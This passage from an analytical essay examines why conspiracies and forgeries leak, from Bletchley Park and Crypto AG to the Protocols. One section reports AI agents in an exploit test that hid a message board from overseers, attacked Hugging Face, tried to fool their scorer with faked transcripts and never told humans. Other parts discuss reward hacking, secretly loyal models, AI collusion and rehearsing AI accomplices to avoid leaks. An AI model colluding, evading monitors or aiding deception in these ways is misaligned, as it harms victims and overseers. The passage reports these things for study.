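The philosopher Kurtis Hagen gives the fullest critique in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He objects first to the headcounts. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the entire staff of the National Security Agency, and the 6,700 in the Tuskegee case are the officers of today's Public Health Service. Grimes knew these numbers were too high, but chose them because a larger N makes p smaller, which favours the conspirators. He then applied this p to the whole staff of NASA, though Hagen thinks only a few hundred people might have needed to know about a hoax. With 300 people, the chance of exposure reaches 95% after about 2,400 years at the lowest rate and 41 years at the highest.

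Grimes in effect measured leaks per employee rather than leaks per person who knows the secret. If the same share of employees knows the secret at NASA as at the National Security Agency, his answer for NASA is still about right, because he overcounted the people who know by the same factor in both. The errors don't cancel for a group of five who all know everything. If only 300 people at the National Security Agency knew about PRISM, the true rate per person was a hundred times higher, and five such people would keep a secret for about 490 years on average. A small group would therefore still have an advantage, but the 490-year figure depends heavily on the guess that 300 people knew.

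Three cases are also very few, and they may not be typical, because all three are secrets that were exposed. Martin Robbins, a reader in the discussion under nmrqip's comment, argued that three numbers so far apart could not give a general value of p. Chris Bauch, the paper's handling editor, answered that three estimates were better than none.

Even the durations are disputed. The Tuskegee study began in 1932, but Grimes started the clock in 1947, arguing that the study only became unethical when the doctors withheld penicillin. Hagen replies that the doctors had deceived the men from the beginning, and that what matters is how long people kept the secret. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee rate to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Hagen also says that Tuskegee alone refutes Grimes, since thousands of people kept a secret for four decades. That is too strong, because at Grimes's lowest rate 6,700 people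 have about a one in three chance of lasting 40 years, so one such case is no surprise. But Tuskegee does undermine Grimes's summary, which says that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". At the same rate, 1,000 people would keep their secret for about 245 years on average.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M R. X. Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Whitehurst took no part in the fraud at his laboratory, Snowden discovered a programme that others had set up, and Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job. Hagen concedes that they were insiders of a kind, because they worked for or with the institutions. If so, the risk of exposure depends on how many people could come across the secret, and an organisation's size is a poor guide to that number. The doctors at Tuskegee, for example, published their results in medical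 journals, where any colleague could read them.

The weakest assumption is that a single leak ends a deception. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the company's cooperation with the National Security Agency, and two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out. Their accounts had little effect until Snowden produced documents. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors. Buxtun tried repeatedly before he succeeded, and a group that included another Public Health Service employee, Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial about the Tuskegee study to two leading newspapers without result.

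Failed leaks do not by themselves invalidate Grimes's calculation, because he calculates p from the time until a secret really came out. His p is the rate of leaks that people believed. It could be low because participants seldom talk, or because they talk and nobody believes them. Both are equally useful to a deceiver, and he can encourage both, for example by keeping documents away from participants so that they have nothing to show a journalist.

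Finally, the model treats each participant's chance of talking as independent of the others', but colleagues share a boss, a cause and fears. If one of them talks, others may follow, or his punishment may silence them. Grimes suggests that a deceiver who began getting rid of his accomplices would cause panic among the rest and raise p. The group's structure also matters, because members are easier to watch and discipline in a single hierarchy than in a plot spread over several organisations. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for about six years before the public found out, and no insider exposed it in that time.

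### Large secrets that held

Some secrets with thousands of participants lasted for decades. In the model's terms, compartmentalisation lowers N, the number of people who have anything to reveal, while loyalty and fear lower p.

During the Second World War, about 10,000 people at Bletchley Park and its outstations helped to read German messages enciphered on Enigma and other machines. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra. To protect this source, they had to keep the Germans trusting their ciphers, which took some active deception. When decrypts revealed the route of a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the British would fly a reconnaissance plane within sight of it before attacking, so that the enemy would blame the plane. The plane's crew thought they were on an ordinary search.

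Staff in one hut at Bletchley generally did not know what their colleagues in the next one did, and a woman who tended a codebreaking machine might never read a decrypted message. Many who received the intelligence did not know where it came from, since early reports credited it to an invented spy called Boniface. Anyone who talked could be sent to prison under the Official Secrets Act, but fear was probably not the main reason for the silence, because it lasted long after the war, when most of the staff had returned to civilian life. Some married couples reportedly found out only in the 1970s that both had worked there. The staff had believed in the cause, and they had little to gain by talking.

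One member of staff, John Cairncross, did pass decrypts to the Soviet Union in 1942 and 1943, but the Soviets had no wish to tell the Germans. A Polish historian published part of the story in 1967, and a French officer did so in 1973. It became widely known only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of the intelligence, published *The Ultra Secret*. At Grimes's lowest rate, 10,000 people had about a 31% chance of avoiding a fatal leak for the 29 years after the war. At his highest rate, there should have been about 70 such leaks, so that rate clearly does not apply to people like these.

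The Soviet Union relied more on fear. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. Biopreparat employed some 30,000 people at its height. Many were told only a cover story about civilian research, and some scientists with partial clearance were told that the work was purely defensive. The KGB vetted the staff, watched them at work and decided who could travel abroad. Loyalty also played a part. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans were hiding a programme of their own until he toured American sites in 1991.

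Western governments had suspicions, especially after an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but for about fifteen years they had no senior witness. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a business trip to Paris. Compartmentalisation had kept junior staff from knowing much, but a director had to know what his institute was for. Pasechnik was also one of the few people the KGB let travel abroad. The British and American governments at first kept his account secret and pressed the Soviet leadership in private. The public learned of the programme only in the early 1990s. Alibek, who knew more about it, defected to the United States in 1992.

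Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. From 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly owned it, and they had the machines rigged so they could read customers' messages. Only a handful of managers knew. The salesmen and most of the engineers worked in good faith, and they were convincing because they believed what they told customers.

The secret was at risk because the company needed good engineers, who might notice that the ciphers were weak. In 1977 the company fired one of them, Peter Frutiger, after he fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines on his own initiative and the Americans could no longer read Syrian messages. When the company hired another gifted engineer the next year, American officials worried that she was clever enough to discover the secret.

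In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He had not known that the company's machines were rigged. The company paid a million dollars for his release, then dismissed him and asked for the money back. This angered him, and he told his story to the press. Former colleagues shared their own suspicions, and in 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* reported in detail that the machines were rigged. Crypto AG denied everything. Several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts, but many others kept buying, and Iran soon resumed its purchases.

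The Germans got scared and sold their share to the CIA, which kept running the company until 2018. Newspapers reported the suspicion after Bühler's arrest, but for a quarter of a century nobody outside the operation had proof. The proof came in February 2020, when *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on the CIA's classified internal history of the operation.

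## What changes when machines replace the accomplices

Crypto AG's owners would have worried less about their gifted engineers if software could have done the same work without objecting or reporting them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this idea to political power in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce. These people can refuse orders, strike or warn others, so a ruler or plotter has to keep enough of them on his side. AI that did their work on one person's orders would end that dependence. It could develop weapons for a coup without human workers who might blow the whistle, and afterwards it could replace even the supporters who had helped the plotter win.

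They don't expect AI to be that obedient by default, because there will be pressure to build systems that follow the law, but they worry that leaders will push for exceptions. In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that carries out any legal instruction. The chief executive could then have it build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to their successors, without any human knowing. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and, for the military scenarios, robots that can replace soldiers, both of which were a long way off in 2025.

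A deception requires less capable AI than a coup does, because so much of the work is writing. In the invented town, AI could already replace the clerk who drafts the daily bulletin, the translators, the people who pose as residents' cousins, and the forgers of letters, photographs and voices. An AI agent with access to the telephone exchange could probably reroute the calls too. People would still have to give the orders, pay for the computers and guard the road. The doctor who hands out masks would also be hard to replace, because her patients have known her for years.

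People in the two groups of jobs differ in how much they know. A clerk who invents casualty figures knows they are false, but a doctor or a road guard can do the job in good faith. AI therefore tends to replace accomplices and leave the unwitting participants. In the leak formula, this lowers the number of people who know the secret, even if the total number of staff hardly falls.

### What the operators still did themselves

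Operations that have used AI so far combine it with human staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one of its reports on banned ChatGPT users, describes a romance scam that probably ran from Cambodia. Its operators posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. A chatbot greeted anyone who clicked on an advertisement. Human staff then took over much of the conversation, with ChatGPT's help, and a "mentor" pressed the victim for larger and larger payments. The scam had separate departments, and its Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with their Indonesian-speaking workers. AI had replaced the interpreters and some of the receptionists, but the scam still employed many people who could reveal it. A few of them told ChatGPT that they worked as scammers when they asked it for tax advice.

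AI can write propaganda more easily than it can supply an audience for it. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six accounts each posted one of them. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views and the least viewed got 57, probably mostly because the first came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the second from one with 827. The same user asked for help with a proposal for interfering in elections, apparently in Africa, that involved recruiting local agents and organising large events. OpenAI found no sign that any of this took place, but the planners evidently thought they would need local people.

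The largest operation in the report also had a large staff. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The status reports suggested at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. They listed more than 100 tactics, from flooding conversations with irrelevant posts to forging documents and impersonating American officials. The operation also ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines.

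Officials reporting to their superiors have reason to exaggerate, so the numbers may be too high, but OpenAI could confirm parts of the story. One report described a website that published dissidents' personal information under the title "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same unusual phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024.

In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised China's treatment of Inner Mongolia. The plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report that was plainly about the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. A human planner who refused might have slowed the campaign down or warned its target,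 but ChatGPT's refusal did little to hinder the operators.

The campaign seems to have failed. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each when OpenAI checked, and the user admitted in their own report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

### Mia Clark's employees

In October 2026 OpenAI described a more successful operation, which it named Dark Clark. Russian operators ran a false think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Its local employees interviewed real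 experts and, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians.

The operators recruited other unwitting participants by email. They posed as education officials in Peru and got some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Second World War nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles. Some schools sent back photographs. The story reached the Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban for Bandera's admirers. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the operation's impact 5 on a six-point scale, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted.

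AI seems to have contributed little to this result. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* reports that the operators mostly had ChatGPT write accounts of their activities for their superiors, and that fake material made with AI was a minority of the work. OpenAI thought the methods largely resembled those used before generative AI, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The Internet Research Agency had set up a similar false news outlet in 2020.

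Dark Clark does suggest that AI could replace local accomplices, which matters more than cheap writing. The centre's researchers were real people working for a false employer, and their good faith made the centre convincing, as the salesmen's had at Crypto AG. A deceiver who wants unwitting staff in another country has usually needed at least one accomplice there who speaks the language to hire and supervise them, and that person might reveal the deception. An AI-made manager that writes fluent Spanish can do the job instead. The staff can still become suspicious, for instance if their director never turns up to a meeting, but they have less to reveal because they don't know whom they really work for.

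### Records at the AI company

OpenAI learned about both operations without anyone inside them talking, because the operators had typed their own reports into ChatGPT. When someone uses a model that a company hosts, every request goes to the company's computers, where the company can store it with the reply, the time and the account. These records are a new source of leaks. The Social Design Agency's files became public only after hackers or an intelligence service obtained them, whereas the Dark Clark operators sent theirs directly to an American company that looks for such operations.

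Investigators tend to learn more from the records than from the finished propaganda. The Takaichi campaign material that OpenAI found online didn't appear to come from its models, so the posts alone would not have led back to the ChatGPT user. In the Russian case, OpenAI concluded from reports about salaries, hiring and dismissals that the operators controlled the think tank and weren't just observing it, according to the article *OpenAI* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators wanted a shortcut, as other users do, but "in this case it helped get them caught".

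Instructions can be as revealing as reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who asked for images and comments criticising American tariffs and specified that President Trump should appear in them but Xi Jinping should not, a request that readers of the posts would not see. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed another Russian-run think tank, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. Avcıoğlu (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* that its operators asked ChatGPT, in Russian, to remove signs that a Russian speaker had written their English posts.

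An operator's reports are good evidence of who was involved and what they intended, but weaker evidence of what they achieved. The people behind Dark Clark asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for. OpenAI had to check each claim against news stories and posts, and it could not confirm them all.

A deceiver who uses a hosted model instead of human writers avoids the risk that the writers will talk, but takes on the risk that the company running the model will notice the operation. If the second risk is as large as the first, he has gained no secrecy. Nobody knows how large it is. OpenAI can only report on people who use its models and whom it catches, so the published cases have the same selection bias as the known frauds. An operation that never used an American model would be missing from these reports. The Chinese operation's local use of DeepSeek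 and Qwen is known only because one participant also used ChatGPT for editing.

Open-weight models leave no records with a provider, because users run them on their own computers and the maker never sees the prompts. The best of them lag some months behind the best closed models. That gap may matter to someone who wants to break into a well-defended network, but it hardly matters for writing fluent Spanish emails, which models could do years ago. A government that controls the AI companies in its own country may not need open weights, because it can tell a company to keep quiet.

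Operators who run a model privately may still have prompts and drafts stored on their own machines, and hackers can steal these as they stole the Social Design Agency's chats. Somebody also has to maintain those machines and may work out what they are for. The deceiver has to trust the model's maker too. Forethought warns that a foreign government could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, and that testers might find it very hard to detect. Such a model could work for a deceiver for years while serving someone else, as a human mole could.

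### Whether copies of one model leak

Copies of one AI model depart from the leak formula's assumption of independence much more than human helpers do, because the copies share the same training and tend to respond the same way to the same situation. If a model's training makes it go along with a deception, a thousand copies will probably go along too.

Suppose each AI helper has a 0.1% chance of leaking over the life of a deception. The table compares helpers that act independently with helpers that always act alike.

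| Number of AI helpers | Chance of at least one leak if they act independently | Chance if they all act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,200 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the right-hand column, the deceiver can add helpers without adding risk, but if one helper leaks, they all do. A journalist might find a question that gets one fake resident to reveal its instructions, even if it has nothing like a conscience, and then ask all the others the same question. A human network rarely fails this way, because the trick that makes one accomplice talk may not work on the next.

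Real copies fall somewhere between the two columns. Each copy receives different messages, and even identical copies given the same request can act differently because their output is partly random.

A deceiver can also rehearse the deception thousands of times with copies of an AI helper and count how often one reveals it, which he could never do with people. If none of n independent rehearsals ends in a leak, he can be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean rehearsals, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean a 70% chance of at least one leak among 1,200 helpers acting independently. To bring that chance below 5%, he would need about 70,000 clean rehearsals. This is feasible with software, and he can try to repair any weakness he finds in every copy. However, the calculation only holds if the copies behave in rehearsal as they would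 in the real deception, where they will meet people and questions he did not foresee.

### How 1,200 agents gave themselves away

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents did something that many of them recognised as wrong, and none of them alerted a human. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on these discovered that they could leave messages for one another in directory names on Artifactory, a service they downloaded software from.

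OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that would score them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. No human had ordered any of this, and the agents weren't trying to mislead a population. But the case shows how AI helpers can behave when they see others misbehave.

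Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, for attempts to alert a human. They found between three and six agents that had considered it and none that had tried. Some noted that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no user they could tell, and didn't look for another route. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. There was some dissent, but it stayed within the group. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

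This does not establish a leak rate of zero. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the agents ran with reduced safeguards. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they call unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation might have contacted a person if they had had an obvious way to do so. But a deceiver would choose which tools his AI helpers have, and he would be unlikely to give them a way to report him.

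The coordination came to light slowly, through its side effects. An agent had left the first note in Artifactory on 12 May, during an earlier training run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

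On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down, and OpenAI found that someone had taken over the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files they had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

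An outage, a victim and a set of matching passwords exposed the problem without any agent needing a guilty conscience. A whistleblower might have exposed it in May. People had seen parts of it much earlier but, like the analysts whom Davis and Grabo describe, they did not get the right conclusion to the right level. A purely verbal deception would leave fewer traces of this kind, because false messages need not overload a server or damage anyone's computers.

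Once OpenAI knew where to look, it had a great deal of evidence, because the agents had written down their plans and reasons in detail. Few of them seem to have thought about hiding from humans. They tried instead to mislead the scoring program, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and used it in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The investigators noticed only small tests of this method, but they might have missed subtler uses. A model's written reasoning can also leave out things it did. Records of AI accomplices are therefore most useful when nobody has given the AI a reason to falsify them, and a deceiver who expects investigators would have good reason to instruct the AI to do so.

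### How cheating spreads

When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. An experiment suggests that agents may need even less encouragement. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An agent could report the faulty test, submit correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

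When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

A deceiver could exploit both tendencies by wording the instructions carefully and placing each new AI helper among others already taking part in the deception. He would not have to find a model with bad intentions. But cheating on a programming test is a minor offence, and the same agents might refuse to tell a town that its neighbours have fled.

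The same openness to influence also endangers him. OpenAI found that the July agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. Anyone on the board could use any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least one agent then trusted a signature without checking it. An investigator who got into such a channel might be able to give the whole group new orders, such as sending its files to a newspaper.

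### Would many AIs collude?

If AI helpers came from different makers and had different goals, they might be less willing to keep one another's secrets. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that collusion among many AI systems would be fragile. To deceive the people in charge, every system able to expose the plan has to go along with it and expect the others to do the same. People can make this harder by training systems in different ways, giving them no shared memory or private channel, and having some check the others' work, with rewards for finding deception. As with human accomplices, the more systems of this kind there are, the more chances there are that one will expose the plan.

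Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, thinks that such arrangements stop working once AI is intelligent enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he imagines one AI that designs a machine and another, with different goals, that checks the design for hidden dangers. The designer could commit to sharing whatever it gains with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the two can examine each other's code, or reason well enough about it, the checker can verify that the designer will keep its word, without a long acquaintance or even a conversation. Humans can't verify commitments this way, so they would be left out of the deal. Yudkowsky concludes that a group of sufficiently intelligent systems can probably act as a single agent, however carefully people try to set them against one another.

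The main question is whether AI systems with conflicting goals could trust one another without the help that human conspirators need, such as time, private meetings and threats. The July agents fall short of what Yudkowsky describes. They needed tens of thousands of messages, overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, then went ahead because none had arrived. By Drexler's standards, cooperation should also have been easy for them, because most were copies of one model, many faced the same problem, and none stood to gain by reporting the rest.

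Yet the agents' behavior casts doubt on one of Drexler's safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate. Some then gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others, which is more cooperation than one would expect from systems assigned separate tasks. An AI from a different maker, rewarded for reporting, might have behaved differently, but nobody has tested this at the same scale.

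Even if Drexler is right, his safeguards help only when whoever sets up the AI systems wants them to report one another. A company worried about its own models can arrange that. The organisation in the invented town would instead use copies of a single model that share a memory, answer only to the organisation and gain nothing by speaking up.

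## Contradictions between messages and forged documents

The residents of the invented town can compare what the organisation has told them, even if none of its staff reveal the deception. A false account has to be consistent with itself and with what its targets already know, and both get harder as the account grows.

### Counting the pairs

Any two statements may conflict, so the number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the number of statements. Ten statements form 45 pairs, and n statements form n(n − 1)/2.

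The statements must also fit the facts that the targets know. If the residents know 50 relevant facts, checking n statements against them takes another 50n comparisons. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that each pair of statements has an independent one in 10,000 chance of conflicting.

| Statements | Pairs | Comparisons with 50 known facts | Chance that at least one pair conflicts |
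|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 500 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50,000 | over 99.9% |

The main risk for a small deception is contradicting what people already know. At around 100 statements, the risk that its statements contradict each other is just as large, and a deception with 1,000 statements is expected to contain about 50 such internal contradictions.

Most pairs of statements in a real deception are unlikely to conflict because they are about unrelated things, such as a bulletin about masks and a text about a cousin's dog. But three statements can conflict even when any two of them are consistent. Suppose a cousin writes that she is sleeping in the northern reception centre, a bulletin places that centre in the sports hall, and a neighbour hears that the sports hall has been locked since Monday. Someone who checks only pairs will miss this conflict, and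 checking every group of three among 1,000 statements would mean checking about 166 million groups.

Central records reduce the work of finding contradictions. If all 1,000 messages take their facts from one sheet with 20 entries, the organisation has to check the 190 pairs of entries against each other once, and then check each message against the 20 entries. That makes 20,190 comparisons, about 4% of the original number. The British officers who ran double agents in the Second World War kept central records for this reason. But whenever a writer improvises, somebody has to add the new detail to the sheet, for example that the cousin shares a room with a dentist. A complete record is also the most damaging thing a hacker could steal, and the Social Design Agency had its records stolen.

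The other remedy is to keep the story short and vague. "Everyone is safe in the north" leaves far less to contradict than a named hall, a room number and a description of dinner. However, vagueness causes problems when people ask questions. A cousin who can't tell her family where she slept last night will worry them more than one who gets a detail wrong.

### A city named too early

Consistency is even harder to maintain in a forged document, because the forger has to match the facts of somebody else's life. The Donation of Constantine purports to be a decree by the fourth-century Roman emperor Constantine, granting Pope Sylvester supremacy over the other great churches and control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. A forger probably wrote it soon after the middle of the eighth century, and it became widely known about a hundred years later. Almost everyone accepted it from the ninth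 century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it to support their authority.

In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla challenged the Donation of Constantine almost phrase by phrase in his *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, reminding the forger of the old proverb that liars need good memories. The decree places the church of Constantinople, among others, under the pope. But Constantine supposedly issued it within days of his baptism, when the place was still a town called Byzantium, and near the end of the same document he announces that he intends to build a city there and name it after himself.

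Valla found many smaller slips. The decree mentions "satraps" among the emperor's advisers, a title no Roman official held. It describes the emperor's diadem as a crown of gold and gems, but in Constantine's day a diadem was a band of cloth. Valla also looked for traces that a real gift would have left. He owned coins issued by emperors after Constantine, but nobody had ever seen a coin from a pope who ruled Rome in their place. The document's defenders cited an old biography of Sylvester as its source, and Valla replied that the many copies of that book contained no such grant.

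Anachronisms are hard for a forger to avoid because he does not think of most of them as claims. He knows he is inventing the gift of Italy and can take care over it, but he writes "satraps" or "crown" without noticing that he has asserted anything. Early readers probably missed these slips because their Latin and their idea of a crown were much like his. Catching them took a reader who knew ancient usage better than the forger did. Later scholars used the same slips to date the text, since several of its words and phrases match eighth-century documents from the papal chancery, most closely those written under Pope Paul I between 757 and 767.

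The forgery was nearly 700 years old when Valla refuted it. People had relied on it for almost 600 years, though some had contested it since 1001. Valla's translator, Christopher Coleman, notes that the churchman Nicholas of Cusa had made some of the same arguments seven years earlier, in places better. But Valla was also secretary to Alfonso, king of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who wanted the document refuted because he was in dispute with the pope over Italian territory. Even so, Valla's treatise was not printed until 1517.

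### Fifty borrowed paragraphs

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forgery presented as the record of a secret Jewish plan to rule the world. History Today's *A Racist Forgery is Revealed* dates its first publication to 1903, in Russia, and suggests somebody produced it for the tsar's secret police. An official named Sergei Nilus included it in a book in 1905. Few people noticed it until after the Russian revolution of 1917, when many wanted a simple explanation of what had happened. Translations then spread across Europe.

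Philip Graves, the Constantinople correspondent of The Times, exposed the *Protocols* as a forgery in three articles in August 1921, which the newspaper reprinted as *The Truth About "The Protocols"* (1921). The discovery came from a Russian landowner who had fled to Constantinople after the civil war. In Russia, he had looked for a secret organisation like the one in the *Protocols* and found only a monarchist one. In Constantinople, he bought some old books from a former secret police officer, and a passage in one of them, a small French volume without a title page, reminded him of the *Protocols*.

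The book was a satire on Napoleon III by Maurice Joly, a Paris lawyer, published in the 1860s. In it the ghost of Machiavelli explains to the ghost of Montesquieu how a modern despot can control the press, the courts and the masses, and there is no Jewish plot. Graves printed the two texts side by side and counted at least 50 paragraphs of the *Protocols* that paraphrase Joly, mostly in Joly's order. Joly's Machiavelli boasts that his press will have a hundred arms like the Hindu god Vishnu, and the supposed Elders promise the same of their newspapers. Both texts also include the point that a government borrowing at 5% will have paid interest equal to the loan after 20 years, twice the loan after 40 and three times after 60, and will still owe the debt.

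Graves's evidence was stronger than a contradiction because Joly's book was decades older and the resemblances were too many and too odd for chance. Anyone could also repeat the comparison. The forger seems to have copied because he was in a hurry. Graves guessed that the forger was a minor official ordered to produce proof of a conspiracy at short notice.

Nilus had given contradictory accounts of the text's origin before anyone found Joly's book. In one edition, he reported that a woman had stolen it from a leading Freemason in France. In another, he said a friend had found it in the safes of a Zionist headquarters. In a third, he called it a plan that Theodor Herzl, the founder of political Zionism, had submitted to a congress in Basel in 1897. But these versions appeared years apart and in different languages, and few readers had more than one of them.

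The *Protocols* were first published in 1903 and proved a forgery 18 years later, though a large public had believed in them for only about four of those years. The timing of the proof depended on chance. Graves's informant thought that Joly's book must be very rare, since anybody who had read it would have recognised at once that the *Protocols* copied it. The Times hoped that the legend would be forgotten, but it still circulates, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM).

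### The price of staying hidden

Language errors and repeated habits exposed a Russian campaign that began in January 2014. Researchers call it Secondary Infektion, after a Soviet operation that blamed the United States for AIDS. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020), published by the network analysis company Graphika, traced at least 2,500 pieces of content to the campaign, in seven languages and on more than 300 platforms. Many of the stories relied on images of supposedly leaked letters, and the researchers found about 250 images, nearly all of them suspected forgeries.

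Some of the forgeries were careless. A letter from the head of Sweden's defence research agency, Jan-Olof Lind, bore the signature "Lindt". A fake blog post by the Swedish politician Carl Bildt about election interference still had the headline of a real one about Syria. The English often had mistakes typical of Russian speakers, such as missing articles and questions like "Why the truth is concealed?" Natalia Jaresko, then Ukraine's finance minister, came across a letter in her name and publicly corrected its formatting and English. Nimmo and colleagues treat the language errors only as supporting evidence, because many people make them.

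The operators' habits were more useful for linking one story to the next. They typically posted a forged letter on one site, then spread the story and its translations through the same combinations of blogs and forums, using a new account for nearly every post. In October 2019, somebody posted what seemed to be genuine documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States. Genuine documents would contain no forger's mistakes to link them to the campaign, but Graphika's *UK Trade Leaks* found that these had spread in much the same way as the campaign's forgeries. Reddit, one of the sites involved, attributed the leak to the campaign that December. The researchers' total of 2,500 items has the usual selection bias, since they counted only those that showed the campaign's known habits.

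The operation used new accounts as a precaution, so that an investigator who found one could learn almost nothing from it about the others. Graphika's *The Techniques*, the report's chapter on methods, describes one account that posted its only story less than 14 minutes after its creation, and another that lasted only seven minutes. The precaution worked for over five years. Facebook first exposed some of the accounts in May 2019, and a month later *Operation Secondary Infektion* (Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues, 2019) described the operation's activity across dozens of platforms.

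But a new account has no followers, so each post started without an audience. Many Reddit forums automatically rejected posts from accounts created the same day, but the operators kept trying. When readers did see a story, some mocked it as the work of Russian trolls. A few conspiracy websites and Russian state outlets passed on forged letters as real, but otherwise hardly anyone seems to have believed them. Graphika concluded that the campaign had less impact for the effort than any other it had studied. The campaign's one large success was the leak of the trade documents, which became news in Britain only after somebody emailed them to activists and the Labour Party.

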